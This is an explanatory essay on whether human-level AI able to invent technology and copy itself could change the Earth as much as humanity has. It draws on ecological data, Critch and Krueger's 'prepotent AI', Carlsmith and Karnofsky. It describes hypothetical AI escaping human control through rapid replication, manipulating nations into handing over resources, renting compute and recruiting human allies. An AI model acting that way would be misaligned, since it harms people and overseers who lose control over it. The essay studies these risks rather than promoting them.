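# Would human-level AI that can invent technology and reproduce itself change the Earth as much as humans have?

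## The claim, and how much humans have changed the Earth

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a skilled person can do, without being smarter than the best people. Researchers disagree about how much such systems would change the world. According to one argument, if they could invent technology and reproduce themselves, they would change the Earth at least as much as humans have, even if no single system were smarter than a person. The reason given is that humans altered the planet on a large scale after they gained these two abilities, and AI systems may come to share them.

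"Human-level" is a weaker requirement here than in some well-known definitions. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes this definition, which includes manual work and requires machines to cost less than human workers. Human-level AI in the sense above only needs to do the intellectual work, and it could cost more than a human salary.

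Inventing technology means devising a new tool, material or process and getting it to work, which usually takes experiments as well as ideas. Critch and Krueger describe a much stronger ability, "technological autonomy", which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. One human-level system would fall far short of that, but a very large number working together might reach it, so the claim is about what a population of AI systems could do. Critch and Krueger would count such a population as an "AI system", since they use the term for any collection of automated decision-making units.

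Self-replication means making working copies of oneself that can make copies in turn. AI could do this through digital copying or physical reproduction. Digital copying means running another instance of an AI system on existing computers. The new instance starts with everything the original has learned, whereas a new person takes about two decades to raise and educate. Physical reproduction means machines building the chips, power plants, robots and factories that further machines need. Digital copying has to stop when the existing computers are full, and only physical reproduction adds more computers.

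### Large, harmful and unstoppable

Critch and Krueger use three nested categories to separate claims that people often conflate: that AI would have a very large effect, that nobody could stop it, and that the effect would be harmful. The widest category is transformative AI, whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The next is what they call prepotent AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which humans could not stop. The narrowest is AI whose effects humans could not survive. A system can be transformative without belonging to either narrower category, because humans might still be able to halt or reverse what it did.

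The growth of the human economy was an enormous change that was in many ways good for people but disastrous for many wild animals. More people now live longer than at any time in history, according to *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere*. Stopping a change does not necessarily reverse it. A ban ended commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, yet their populations have recovered only very partially, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

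The two-sentence claim concerns only the size of the change, which could be judged by two standards. Matching the agricultural or industrial revolution alone is a lower standard than matching all the change humans have caused, which includes both revolutions. Critch and Krueger treat the two standards as roughly equivalent. The claim uses the higher one, so how hard it is to meet depends on what humans have done to the planet, and ecologists have measured a good deal of that.

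### Living things

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), the most widely used census of living matter, draws on hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass, or total mass, of each major group of organisms. It counts only carbon, so that differences in water content don't distort the comparison. It estimates that humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes), livestock about 0.1, and all wild mammals together 0.007.

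*The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), by Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, revised the mammal figures. It used live weight, which is about six times the weight of the carbon. It estimated livestock at 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million, wild land mammals at 20 million (likely range 13 to 38 million) and wild marine mammals at 40 million (20 to 80 million). In comparable units, its estimate for all wild mammals is about 40 percent higher than the earlier census's. Humans and livestock still outweigh wild mammals by about 17 to one. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which includes pets, puts wild mammals at 5 percent of mammal biomass.

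Santini and colleagues criticized this method and proposed multiplying locally measured animal densities by the area in which each species lives, which gave a total of 55 million tonnes for 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that this approach yields ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts count, and 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every Australian. Researchers mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so the measured densities tend to be higher than the average across a species' range. The reply is persuasive, but the dispute matters little for the comparison with humans, because wild mammals would have to weigh many times more than either side believes to outweigh us.

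Comparisons with the distant past are less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that the total mass of wild mammals was once about six times what it is now, and that the mass of all mammals has still quadrupled because people and their livestock added more than wild mammals lost. They warned that values from before human influence are very hard to estimate. Media and advocacy groups have largely ignored that warning, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) estimated that the mass of wild mammals was once about ten times today's.

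Mammals are a small part of life, however, and human bodies make up only about 0.01 percent of all living mass, roughly the same as termites. By weight, humans have most affected plants, which hold about four-fifths of the world's biomass. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) reports that the dry mass of plants has roughly halved since farming began, from about two trillion tonnes to one trillion. Crops replaced only about 1 percent of the loss. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites an estimate that humans also take roughly a third of each year's plant growth on land.

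The same work gives the usual estimates of extinction rates. Before humans had much influence, between 0.1 and 1 species per million died out each year. The current rate is 100 to 1,000 times higher, or between 10 and 1,000 species per million each year. The range is wide because biologists know so little about most species, but even its low end is far above the earlier rate.

### Land, objects, air and energy

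How much of the land have humans altered? It depends on what counts as altered. Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues (2025), in *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems*, mapped 16 kinds of pressure, among them housing, crops, roads, mines and landfills. For each small patch of land they multiplied the share that an activity covers by a figure for its intensity, such as 0.85 for housing and 0.30 for pasture. They then combined the results with the formula

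H = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂)(1 − H₃)…

in which each H on the right is the score for one activity. A patch that is half housing and half pasture scores 0.425 for the first and 0.15 for the second, or about 0.51 in all. However many activities overlap, the score cannot pass 1.

On this scale, in about 2022, 10 percent of land showed high modification, 20 percent moderate, 27 percent low and 43 percent very low. The maps leave out Antarctica, and they understate the area that people use because they also omit traditional practices such as shifting cultivation and hunting. By a looser test, human pressure is measurable on about 75 percent of land, according to *Functional saturation of Earth’s habitable domains*. A third is a reasonable middle figure for the share of land that people have changed. Cropland covered 12 percent of ice-free land by 2000 and pasture another 22 percent, according to *The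 Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene*. The moderate and high classes of Theobald and colleagues add up to nearly the same share, 30 percent.

Human-made mass is the total weight of the objects people have made, such as buildings, roads and machines. Elhacham and colleagues compared it with the dry weight of everything alive. They counted only objects still in use, which excludes rubbish and the earth that miners and builders dig up and leave. Concrete and loose material such as gravel account for most of the weight, but plastic alone weighs twice as much as all animals. In 1900 human-made mass was about 35 gigatonnes, or 3 percent of living mass. It equalled living mass, at about 1,100 gigatonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. People now add around 30 gigatonnes a year, which averages more than each person's body weight every week.

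The crossover date depends on whether the mass of living things includes their water. Living things hold about as much water as dry matter, and including the water moves the crossover to about 2037, give or take ten years. Elhacham and colleagues call the comparison symbolic, and a tonne of gravel under a road does not affect the planet in the way that a tonne of forest does. Their more useful result is that human-made mass has recently been doubling about every 20 years.

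Humans have changed the atmosphere even over Antarctica and land with a very low modification score. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420 by the mid-2020s, an increase of about half. Burning coal, oil and gas caused most of that rise, and clearing forests added to it.

Energy use is perhaps the simplest measure of human activity. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that human transport uses about 4,000 gigawatts, or one-third of humanity's final energy use (the energy that reaches users). The total is then roughly 12 terawatts (trillion watts), or 1,500 watts per person. This excludes the considerable energy lost in power stations and refineries. The same estimates imply that people's food supplies only about half a terawatt, less than one-twentieth of final energy use.

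All wild land mammals together use about 2 gigawatts to move around, the output of one large power station. Rosenberg and colleagues also multiplied the mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. By that measure, humans move about 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. The animal figures could be off by a factor of three, but humans would still move far more.

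### When the change happened

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*. For most of the time since, humans left little detectable mark on the planet as a whole. The first large one came between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, when around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out. Bar-On and colleagues write that human activity contributed to these extinctions, which leaves room for other causes.

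People had already influenced much of the land before farming spread. *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) combined maps of past populations and land use with current data on biodiversity, and found that people inhabited, used and shaped nearly three-quarters of the land 12,000 years ago. Ellis said in an account from his university, UMBC, that untouched areas were almost as rare then as now. The maps of the distant past are reconstructions, and "shaped" covers everything from hunting and burning undergrowth to building motorways.

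Farming then made larger populations possible, and fossil fuels made them larger still. The human population reached one billion around 1800, two billion around 1930 and four billion around 1974, and has since passed eight billion. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* describes a striking acceleration of human activity during the past century, especially since the 1950s, much of it driven by fossil energy. Human-made mass grew fastest just after the Second World War, at more than 5 percent a year.

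Most of the measured change is recent. About 97 percent of human-made mass dates from after 1900, and because it doubles every 20 years, about half dates from after 2000. Roughly three-quarters of the rise in carbon dioxide came after 1958, when continuous measurements began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Human movement, measured as body mass multiplied by distance travelled, has grown 40-fold since 1850. Over the same period, the total mass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, a decline that the Weizmann Institute of Science attributes mainly to industrial hunting in the middle of the twentieth century. Theobald and colleagues found that human modification increased on 31 million square kilometres of land between 1990 and 2020, about a quarter of the total.

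Wild land mammals are an important exception. Together they weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago and perhaps 50 million in 1850, according to figures collected by Our World in Data. They weigh about 20 million now. If those numbers are anywhere near right, about 70 million of the 100 million tonnes lost disappeared before 1850. Researchers still disagree about the general pattern. *Legacy effects of selective coppicing on forest regeneration in Bronze Age Italy* notes that some think only recent economic growth drastically altered ecosystems, while others trace irreversible changes to the first farmers and herders. Both can be correct about different changes, since much of the loss of large animals happened before people produced concrete and carbon dioxide on today's scale.

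The timing of human changes to the Earth affects how demanding the claim is. Matching the human record could mean changing the Earth as much as humans did in 300,000 years, or as much as they did in the 75 years after 1950. For objects, air and energy, the two amounts are nearly the same. Humans changed the Earth little in the long period before farming, and supporters and critics of the argument disagree about why people gained this power so late.

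Another difficulty with using humans as a yardstick is that they are a single case. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to turn the human record into rough starting probabilities for AI that surpasses humans, which is a stronger system than the claim requires. He began with the half of large animal species that died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knew of no mass extinction caused by the other seven. The figure drops from 50 percent to about 6 percent when averaged over all eight, and to about 0.1 percent when averaged over some 450 species of primate. Freitas-Groff considers humans the most useful comparison of the three because they most obviously have general intelligence. The size of the human effect is well established, but whether to expect a similar effect from another inventive, self-replicating population is a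 matter of judgement.

### Population, affluence and technology

In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren developed a way of dividing environmental impact into parts, which became known as the formula

I = P × A × T

Impact (I) equals population (P) times affluence (A, consumption per person) times technology (T, impact per unit of consumption). This formula is true by definition, so it cannot show what causes impact to grow. The factors also affect one another. Farming, for example, supported more people, who then needed more farming, and *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* places this loop near the start of the human transformation of the biosphere.

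The formula still helps show where the growth came from. Between 1900 and 2020, the population grew nearly fivefold, from about 1.6 billion to 7.8 billion, and human-made mass per person grew more than sixfold, from about 22 tonnes to about 141. Together, these increases raised total human-made mass about 31-fold. If the population had grown as it did but mass per person had stayed at its 1900 level, the total in 2020 would have been around 170 gigatonnes, far below the mass of living things.

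For AI, population is the number of copies running, affluence is the resources each copy uses, and technology is the effect on the world per unit of resource. Replication increases the number of copies. Invention mostly changes the effect per unit of resource, although a more efficient chip or program would also reduce the resources each copy uses.

Unlike physical reproduction, digital copying cannot raise AI systems' total power use beyond what existing computers can draw. Suppose a computing site draws 2 gigawatts, as much as one large power station supplies, and each copy needs 1 kilowatt, a round number chosen for illustration. The site can run two million copies. If a better program needs only half a kilowatt, the site can run four million, but total power use, P × A, is still 2 gigawatts. To use energy at the rate humanity does, 12 terawatts, AI systems would need about 6,000 such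 sites, which people or machines would have to build.

AI could have as much impact as humans while using less energy, because its T could be far higher. Designing a new crop or fertiliser takes little electricity, but can change a great deal of land once farmers adopt it. Our World in Data lists synthetic fertilisers and more productive crop varieties among the ways humans greatly increased the mass of people and livestock. T can also include changes that aren't harmful. Ehrlich and Holdren were concerned with environmental harm, but the claim about AI concerns the size of the change. Inventions that brought carbon dioxide back to 280 parts per million, or restored the missing half of the world's plants, would count as changing the Earth as much as humans have.

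If an AI system designs a fertiliser and people build the plant, spread the product and clear the fields, the result could be attributed to the AI or to the people. In a footnote, Critch and Krueger raise a similar question and leave it open: if one system builds a second, and the second brings about some outcome, did the first bring it about? How much the claim requires depends on how impact is attributed. If AI's impact includes inventions that humans carry out, AI could meet the standard with digital copying alone, while people did all the building. If it includes only the resources that AI systems themselves command, they would also need to reproduce physically or control a large part of what humans have already built.

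## The case that inventive, self-replicating AI would change the Earth as much as humans have

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have changed the Earth on a very large scale.
2. They were able to do so because they can invent technology and multiply.
3. AI systems could come to have both abilities.
4. Humans have nothing else that is both necessary for such change and out of AI's reach.
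5. So AI systems could change the Earth at least as much as humans have.

Ecologists have established through measurement that humans changed the Earth. Why humans were able to do so is a historical question, and some scholars credit culture, population size or energy rather than invention. Whether AI can invent technology and reproduce itself is also an empirical question, and researchers can test part of it on existing systems.

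The hardest premise to support is that humans have nothing else that matters besides the ability to invent and multiply, because a single exception would refute it. Possible exceptions include hands, the legal right to own land, and the trust of other people. The argument needs this premise because invention and multiplication may have been necessary for what humans did without being enough, just as a fire needs air as well as fuel.

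Supporters also need to justify the claim that AI would change the Earth "at least" as much as humans have, since equal abilities suggest an equal effect, not a larger one. They can argue that AI would start with advantages early humans lacked. A new copy needs no upbringing, and power grids, factories and libraries already exist. But humans own all of those things and could refuse to share them.

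Even if every premise is true, together they show only what AI could do. For AI to change the Earth this much, someone has to pay for the copies and their electricity, the copies have to do work that alters the physical world, and nobody can stop them before the changes become that large. Humans multiplied because evolution gave them a drive to reproduce, and an AI system has no such drive unless its training or its owners supply one. The most likely substitute is profit, because companies will run more copies as long as each earns more than it costs. The companies and machines could change the planet without intending to, just as people who wanted heat, transport and electricity raised atmospheric carbon dioxide by half.

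### From Butler to Turing

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea to the years soon after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, when a few readers began to apply his theory to machines. One of them, the English writer Samuel Butler, wrote in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863 that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as they needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he also imagined a time when machines would have their own reproductive organs.

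A whole industry of machines could reproduce even if no single machine in it could copy itself. Butler argued this in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He pointed out that other machines already helped to make nearly every machine, and that many living things, such as plants that depend on bees, also need help to reproduce. Reproduction by a whole industry is still the most plausible way for machines to reproduce physically.

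Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, described a machine of wheels and bands that could learn from experience. He suggested that it "might make others like itself", and that natural selection would then favour the machines best at supplying themselves with fuel. Marshall came close to combining the two abilities in the modern argument, invention and self-replication, but his paper stayed unpublished until 1994. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them. But they don't know the formula for their living material, and without it they will die out.

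The computer scientist Alan Turing mentioned *Erewhon* but put more weight on thinking than on reproduction. In a 1951 passage that Critch and Krueger quote, he predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

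### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger's concept of prepotent AI is the closest modern statement of the claim. AI is prepotent if its effect on the Earth is at least as large as humanity's and no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse that effect, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. The claim needs only the first condition. Changing the form of the effect does not count as stopping it, so an expanding machine industry would still be prepotent if people could redirect it from forests to deserts but could not stop it from building.

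A system can also become prepotent after people have begun to use it. For example, a population of copies might start small and harmless but become prepotent as it grows.

Critch and Krueger think such a system is probably physically possible. Humans are a product of random evolution and natural selection, so it would be odd if nothing could surpass their control over the physical environment. This argument is persuasive on physical possibility, but it is weak evidence on whether anyone could build such a system soon. Critch and Krueger also describe three abilities that might each be enough.

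An AI with technological autonomy, meaning it can out-invent all the world's top experts combined, could build another AI that is prepotent. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its own scientific work in ways that humans could not contend with, much as wild animals cannot contend with human industry expanding into their habitat.

Replication speed is the ability to copy oneself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus killing a large animal. The virus breaks down the animal's cells for material to make more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the immune system, which is a much narrower problem.

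Viruses show that a replicator can overwhelm something far more intelligent than itself. But a virus copies itself using the cell's own machinery, an advantage that AI may lack. AI software can similarly be copied onto existing computers, but there is no equivalent for physical reproduction, because no existing factory turns raw materials into a complete set of chips, power plants and robots without human workers.

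Their remaining route is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. As a precedent they cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one person's highly influential use of language during political unrest. Although social acumen is distinct from invention and replication, it could make up for slow physical reproduction, because a system that controlled much of what humans have built would not have to build it again.

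Critch and Krueger consider what each of these extreme abilities could do alone. The argument from invention and self-replication requires less of each system, since none has to be smarter than a person, but it requires both abilities together and a great many copies.

Critch and Krueger avoid the term "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a mind far more able than the most gifted people in almost every area, from science to dealing with others. An AI system could be extremely dangerous without most of those skills, as the virus example suggests. They also want to assume less about how AI works. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable relies on its behaving roughly like a rational agent, which chooses actions to achieve its goals. An industry of many simpler systems might not behave that way but could still transform the planet. Critch and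 Krueger therefore look for the smallest sets of abilities that would be enough to do so.

### Intelligent agency and the second species argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect large effects, which is that intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world". By intelligence, Carlsmith means a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and experimenting. By agency, he means pursuing objectives using a model of the world, as a person does when they book a flight, check when it leaves and get up early to pack. His evidence is that humans have used both to build Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, and no other species has built anything like them.

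Carlsmith also argues that human minds are far from any hard limit. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. These constraints make it hard to believe that the human brain is the best possible design, although a neuron firing and a chip cycle are too different to conclude that computers think ten million times faster. The argument from invention and self-replication only requires AI to match human minds.

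Carlsmith accepts that people can debate how much of human dominance intelligence explains. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies. He replies that AI systems can also form groups and invent tools. He adds that his picture may require AI to automate more of human thought than the rest of his report assumes. Human-level AI, which can do roughly all intellectual work, would probably meet that stricter condition.

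The examples of chimpanzees and mice respond to the second species argument, which is better known than this one and easily confused with it. According to that argument, humans dominate other animals through their minds, so more capable AI could come to dominate humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a summary by Katja Grace and colleagues, quotes two influential versions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo warned in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2019 about the "gorilla problem" of whether humans can keep their supremacy in a world with machines of "substantially greater intelligence".

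Both versions depend on AI surpassing humans, and both are about who would be in control. If AI never became smarter than the best people, the second species argument would fail, but a billion machines of ordinary human ability might still invent and build enough to transform the planet. Conversely, a superior AI could take control and then change very little.

AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them. That counts against any general rule that the more intelligent species wins, but it doesn't affect the argument from invention, because elephants don't invent technology. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that humans owe their position to shared culture more than to individual minds, and that objection applies to both arguments.

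In a 2019 essay quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), Ngo separated the second species argument from a weaker claim that advanced AI would be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution. The claim about inventive, self-replicating AI falls between the two. It involves a larger change than the industrial revolution but, unlike the second species argument, does not require AI to be superior to humans.

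### How many copies could run

One human-level system would change little by itself, so much depends on how many could run. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, made an influential estimate. He was arguing that AI could overpower humanity, a much stronger conclusion, but his arithmetic applies here as well. He imagined a system that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training it, which means developing it in the first place, would take 10³⁰ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies for a total of

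10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. Karnofsky put that at more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the developer could run about 300 million. If it took 100 days, the developer must have had more computers and could run more than a billion.

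Karnofsky based these numbers on *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra was close on how much companies would spend, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. When another analyst put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

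Better algorithms bring human-level AI sooner, but developers might then train it on fewer computers, which could run fewer copies. The largest training run that the research institute Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would reach his figure in nearly five more years. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produced a human-level system, and each copy cost as much to run as Karnofsky assumed, the same hardware could run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

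Copies might need less computing power than Karnofsky assumed, however. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (a word or part of one). On a set of software tasks, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. To work at human speed, it therefore needed between about 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range.

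Epoch AI used the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day to estimate how many human workers it could match. For tasks that AI could already do, the estimate was about 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000. The true number is very uncertain, but Karnofsky's 300 million looks high for the hardware one company had in 2025.

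The figure of 300 million may not look high for long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model is growing about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, 7 million copies would become 300 million in about three years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for AI agents, which carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year. But demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, so new copies would have to compete with other uses of AI for computers.

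The first human-level systems could also need far more computing than later ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that developers increasingly improve AI by letting it do more computing on each task. If a system needs 100 times as much, the same hardware can run only one-hundredth as many copies, so Karnofsky's 300 million become 3 million. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. GPT-5 is some evidence against this, since Epoch AI put the cost of an hour's debugging at $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But GPT-5 could already do that task, and extra computing helps most on the hardest tasks. Ord also notes that developers could use the extra computing to train better models instead, which need not make each copy more expensive to run.

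*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that 100 million systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. That would be a huge economic change, but much less than adding a second humanity. Karnofsky calls his own population figure just a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. They would have plenty to rent, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that most of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading developers. His conclusion therefore depends less on the initial population than on whether it keeps growing.

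Karnofsky also answers the objection that the copies would have no bodies by comparing them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the Internet. They could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and earn money from research. This is a good answer if AI gets credit for work that humans do on its behalf, but if the machines have to do the work themselves, someone still has to build the robots.

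## The objection that culture, numbers and energy changed the Earth, not intelligence

People had human-level intelligence long before they had much effect on the planet. The human brain did not noticeably improve over the last 12,000 years, when most of the measured change happened, but knowledge, population and available energy all grew. If these explain the transformation, human-level intelligence was not enough to cause it, and machines with the same intelligence might not cause another.

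Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares a Stone Age genius with an average person in modern America. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. She writes that human-level intelligence without a society gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise attribute human power to knowledge and tools rather than biology.

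Energy and numbers are hard to separate from invention. People could not have built today's cities and roads with muscle alone. But coal had been in the ground all along, and people could use it on a large scale only after inventing the pumps, engines and furnaces to mine and burn it. Farming, another invention, came before most of the growth in population. It began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so the earlier climate may partly explain why it didn't begin sooner. Culture is a more serious objection, because invention itself may depend on it.

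### Cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that humans needed it to spread from Africa into nearly every habitat on land. They were responding to John Tooby, Leda Cosmides, Steven Pinker and others, who attribute this spread mainly to "improvisational intelligence", the ability to reason about cause and effect in an unfamiliar place and invent suitable tools there.

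Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning. But they doubt that any person alone could work out everything needed to live in even one habitat. Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who had no trees for firewood and burned seal fat in carved stone lamps. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows, and these are weak when stretched, so they lashed a web of sinew along the back of each bow to take the strain. Other animals have simple traditions, but Boyd and colleagues found no convincing case of one building up into something an individual could not learn alone.

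Two European expeditions to the Arctic were an accidental test of how much culture matters. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, three years' food and a large library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the crew tried to walk out, but all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island and spent two winters there. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, then completed the passage.

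The expeditions differed in more than local knowledge. Lead from tinned food may have poisoned Franklin's men, and he had more than a hundred of them, while Amundsen had only a handful. Inuit groups were also small, so even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed a crew as large as Franklin's.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because the same people lived in the same place with and without certain tools. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The group then had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). For about 40 years people remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them, and the population fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once,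 and their population grew again.

Individual reasoning can even undo a useful tradition. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but the amounts that cause slow poisoning are too small to taste, so a cook who reasoned from taste alone would stop too early. The paper also argues that a population of moderately clever people, inventing and selecting ideas for generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could. Even paper clips and dinner forks developed through a series of worse designs.

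The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about modern technology in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make it radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. Engelbart's team is only one case, but it had the right ideas decades early and still could not supply all the small insights by itself.

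### Tasmania and the number of learners

If knowledge builds up in a population, the population's size may affect how much it can keep. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model of this idea to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He reports that the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by 15 to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared.

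In the model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill, z, changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how widely the results vary, ε is a constant of about 0.577, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Skills that are harder to copy have a higher α relative to β. Average skill holds steady when Δz is zero, which happens when the number of learners is

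N* = e^(α/β − ε)

A skill takes about 83 learners to maintain if α is five times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β. A population that shrank from 2,000 to 500 would keep the first kind of skill and gradually lose the second.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the history in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only type of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Contrary to the model's prediction, the Tasmanians gave up this simple tool but kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

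Henrich also thought the Tasmanians had stopped fishing about 3,800 years ago. He acknowledged that the old fish bones might instead have come from the guts of seals that people had butchered, but he answered that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished. That may be true, but if they never fished, the absence of fishing is not evidence that they lost a skill.

The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. If they learn only from their parents, population size no longer matters. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people start with their parents and then copy anyone who is clearly more successful. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, p multiplies the whole right-hand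 side of the equation, so skills change more slowly but the number of learners needed to maintain them stays the same.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex culture. Only two found that population size made a difference. Four of the others linked complexity only to environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues object that several of these studies used census counts, and argue that the number of people who share information is what matters. In a simulation in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, even rare migration from a larger neighbouring population gave a group of 200 people more tools than it would have had in isolation, which supports that distinction. But archaeologists can seldom tell how many people shared information in the distant past, so the theory is hard to test.

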